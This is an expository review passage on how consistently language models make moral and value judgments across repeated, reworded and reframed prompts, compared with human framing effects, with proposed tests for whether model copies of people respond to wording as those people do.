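*Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (Lee, 2026) compared how consistently eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano, made choices when prompts were repeated and when they were reframed. The study collected 366,120 forced choices, such as whether to protect security or everyone's welfare in a military dilemma. Three to four weeks later, the same prompts produced the same choices 91.7% to 98.6% of the time, depending on the model. But when Lee posed each conflict in five variants, a model made the same choice in all five only 57.4% to 69.2%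 of the time.

Those two ranges exaggerate the difference, because five answers are less likely to all match than two. If a model's choices in the five variants are independent, Lee's figures imply that the answers to any two variants match about 77% to 87% of the time. That is still clearly below the retest figures, so randomness cannot explain most of the instability.

Each model also wrote a new story for every variant rather than paraphrasing the same one, with only the competing values, professional field, severity and time pressure held constant. A person may have a good reason to put security first in a story about a military base but not in one about refugees at a border. Lee's result shows that a model's ranking of abstract values poorly predicts its choice in a particular story, but not that its choices contradict one another.

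### New topics and tasks

Khan and colleagues tested whether a model's resemblance to a culture on some values predicts its resemblance on others. They used a survey that scores countries on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. The models answered on behalf of 65 countries, and the researchers grouped the countries by similarity, first on all six dimensions and then on every smaller subset. Groupings based on only one or two dimensions matched the six-dimension grouping barely better than chance. The same was true of the human data, so the mismatch is partly due to the values being only loosely related. Agreement necessarily improved as dimensions were added, because the six-dimension grouping included those same dimensions.

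In a further test, the researchers prompted the models to answer as people from each of 15 countries. Even with a prompt optimised on half of the questions, the models' answers were on average 1.94 times as far from people's answers as one country's answers were from another's. A researcher predicting Japanese opinion would have done better to use another country's answers than the models'. Rounding is too small to explain a ratio of nearly 2, although a single answer can't match a national average that falls between two options.

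In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a model the same question twice, changing one attribute of the persona, such as whether the person tolerates risk, and measured how much the probability of each answer moved. They did this for 57 attributes in seven pairs of small open models. Each pair was one model before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They used 181 questions to learn how this training altered each attribute's influence, then predicted that influence on 45 new questions.

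The predictions worked fairly well. Multiplying every effect in the untrained model by the same number removed 64% to 79% of the squared error that comes from assuming the persona has no effect. Giving each attribute its own multiplier for each kind of task helped significantly in only two of the seven pairs. However, because these predictions used the untrained model's response to the new question, they don't show that a persona's influence on old questions is enough to predict its influence on new ones.

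In all six pairs that Zhou and colleagues tested with a reworded prompt, multipliers learned afresh from the new wording predicted better than those carried over from the old one. Changing the examples in the prompt or the country in the persona often worsened the carried-over multipliers' predictions less than rewording did. A developer who checks a persona with one prompt template and then deploys it with another therefore needs to check it again.

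### Training a model to be consistent

If inconsistency is a flaw, developers could try to train it away. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) describes similar training of Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model. The model wrote competing arguments about 156 dilemmas from classic novels and judged them in pairs, and the training reinforced the winning arguments.

Before the training, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict on 14.3% of difficult dilemmas. Afterwards, it changed only 6.6%. On other tests, the model did no better or got worse:

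| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Accepts the framing of a user's request for advice | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Most of these changes are small, and they come from a single small model. Putting four selected examples in the untrained model's prompt, which takes less compute than training, produced a starker contrast. It reduced order flips to 2.1% but raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%.

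A copy that condemns every act, however the act is worded, has a flip rate of zero no matter whose values it is meant to reproduce. A low flip rate is therefore weak evidence that a copy is faithful, just as repeatable answers were weak evidence of faithfulness for the simulated Lithuanian employees.

### People are moved by wording too

In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme had a certain outcome and the other was a gamble. When the researchers described the certain outcome as "200 people will be saved", 72% chose that programme. When they described it as "400 people will die", 22% did.

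McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants in which researchers described a moral problem in terms of either gains or losses. When different people read the two descriptions, their average judgments differed by half a standard deviation. After a correction for journals' tendency to publish striking results, the difference was small, at 0.22 standard deviations. The method of asking also matters. Landy, Lemli and colleagues, in *Moral preference reversals*, found in six studies with 719 people that changing how they asked for judgments could reverse which of two actions people judged morally better.

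Most people's answers change with the wording of a question, so a copy whose answers never changed would misrepresent them. If a woman approves of a vaccine programme when she reads about the lives it saves but not when she reads about the deaths it fails to prevent, a copy that simulates her survey answers should do the same, and should change its answers as often as she does.

The available comparisons suggest that models are often more sensitive than people to changes in wording or context, and that they respond to different changes. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave people and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, logically equivalent versions of the same dilemmas. One version might ask whether to do something and the other whether to refrain from it. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning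 LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, switching between the versions changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points, mostly because the models tended to answer "no" to both.

The models also exaggerated the human bias toward doing nothing. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it required action or only carrying on as before. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but they chose it 99.25% of the time when it required only carrying on as before.

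*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a further study suggesting that the two biases come from chatbot training. A version of Llama 3.1 without that training did not show them, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on people's answers in psychology experiments. Developers usually build copies on chatbots, so a copy's answers may be inconsistent in ways that come from the chatbot rather than the target.

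Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, examined the tendency to say "no" in newer models, using 20 dilemmas, ten models and 1.35 million answers. Let $p_{\text{yes}}$ be the probability that a model backs a course of action when backing it takes a "yes" ("Do you approve?"), and $p_{\text{no}}$ the probability when backing it takes a "no" ("Do you oppose?"). Then

$$\text{stance} = p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}} - 1, \qquad \text{bias} = p_{\text{yes}} - p_{\text{no}}.$$

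A model that backs the action 90% of the time in both forms has a stance of 0.8 and no bias. A model that always says "no" has a stance of 0 and a bias of −1, so its answers contain no information about the action.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched off, had an average bias of −0.91. By also swapping the printed order of "yes" and "no", Huang attributed −0.70 of this to a pull towards the word "no" and −0.21 to a pull towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had an average bias of only −0.08, but when neutral labels such as A and B replaced "yes" and "no", it showed a pull of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. In the ordinary format, an opposite pull towards the word "no" may have hidden this tendency.

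Researchers can avoid much of the problem by not asking for a yes-or-no answer. Huang had the models choose between two courses of action and answer in their own words, then used a separate model to classify the answers. Two families of classifier agreed on 99.3% of the answers, and the resulting stances correlated at a median of 0.87 with stances from numerical ratings. Free text worked better for Huang than for van Nuenen and Sachdeva, probably because Huang's models had to choose one of two options.

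### Whether the same changes move both

When items are reworded, a copy can change its answers as often as its target does without being sensitive to the same changes in wording. Suppose rewording changes a woman's answers to 20 of 100 items and also changes 20 of her copy's answers. If the two sets of changes are unrelated, about four items will appear in both. If 15 do, and the answers move in the same direction, the copy has captured something about how she responds to wording.

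*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) came closest to this comparison. The researchers started with dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule might do some good, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then added a detail that tends to sway people, by stating the benefit explicitly, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or changing the strangers to members of the decision-maker's family. They tested 22 models, without giving them personas, on up to 302 dilemmas, and 132 people on 20 of them.

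Both people and models generally became more willing to break the rule. People shifted most when family was at stake (12.2 percentage points), less when suffering was described vividly (10.5), and least when the benefits were stated explicitly (8.3). For most models, stating the benefits explicitly had the largest effect.

Sauter and Schirmer also correlated each model's shifts with people's across the 20 dilemmas. GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65% of the original dilemmas, and its correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.50, depending on the added detail. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small open model, agreed on only 35%, but its correlations were 0.52 for explicit benefits and 0.61 for vivid suffering. Agreement on the original dilemmas evidently did not reliably predict whether a model would respond to changes as people do.

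The correlations are very uncertain. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.44 could easily be due to chance. Each person saw only one version of each dilemma, so about 33 people judged each version if the researchers divided them evenly. The human shift on a single dilemma would then have a standard error of up to 12 percentage points, as large as the average shift. Even a perfect model of the group would correlate only modestly with such noisy measurements.

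A stronger test would give the target and the copy the same versions of the same items. For each item $i$, researchers would calculate the shift

$$s_i = P(\text{yes to version 2}) - P(\text{yes to version 1})$$

separately for the target and the copy, then correlate the two sets of shifts. With a group as the target, half of the members could see each version, so nobody would have to answer the same question twice.

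An individual has to answer both versions, preferably weeks apart so that she doesn't remember her first answer. But people also reverse a fair number of moral judgments in that time when the wording stays essentially the same. The researchers would therefore need to repeat some items unchanged after the same interval to estimate how many reversals to expect from noise alone. If she reverses 14% of the unchanged items and 20% of the reworded ones, most of her reversals on the reworded items are probably noise, and there is little point in testing whether a copy matches them one by one.

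Pooling many items with the same kind of change would be more practical. Researchers could ask her 40 questions about strangers and the corresponding 40 about relatives, then estimate how much more readily she breaks a rule for relatives than for strangers. A copy built from her interview should show a similar difference. None of these studies tested copies of particular people in this way.

### When rewording changes the question

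When a copy answers two versions of a question differently, it is inconsistent only if both versions ask the same thing. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) argues that different answers are not evidence of failure if people could legitimately read the two paraphrases differently. The study therefore focuses on negation, where researchers can specify in advance how the answer should change.

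This objection applies even to the disease problem. Someone might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make it a better outcome than "400 people will die". McDonald and colleagues note that researchers still argue about whether such descriptions convey the same information.

A similar doubt applies to the persuasive remarks in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. The original ended by asking whether he was in the wrong. When the ending became "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. The facts were the same, but the remark could be evidence that he hadn't taken her complaint seriously. We would need people's verdicts on both versions to tell whether the models gave the remark too much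 weight.

Some reported inconsistencies are probably reasonable responses to changes in the scenario. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) instructed three small models to follow one ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, across three versions of a scenario, and found contradictions in up to 78% of comparisons. But they deliberately wrote the versions to raise slightly different moral tensions, which may explain some of the differences between answers.

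A copy can also fail in the opposite way, by giving the same answer when the meaning has changed. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, changed a few words in 30 moral scenarios to give the scenarios quite different meanings. People rated cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" at −2.94, where negative numbers mean immoral, and "to shave him" at +0.48. GPT-4o-mini gave −3.90 and −3.82. It also rated closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito as almost as immoral as closing it on an elderly neighbour. A test that rewarded only consistency would have given the model credit for these answers.

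Researchers can find out which kind of change they have made by asking people. For a group, a separate sample could judge whether the versions are equivalent questions before anyone sees the copy's answers. An individual could compare her two answers after the test. If she says the difference between the versions matters, her change of answer expresses her values, and the copy should change its answer too. If she sees no difference, whether the copy should reproduce the change depends on the copy's purpose, as it does for noise.
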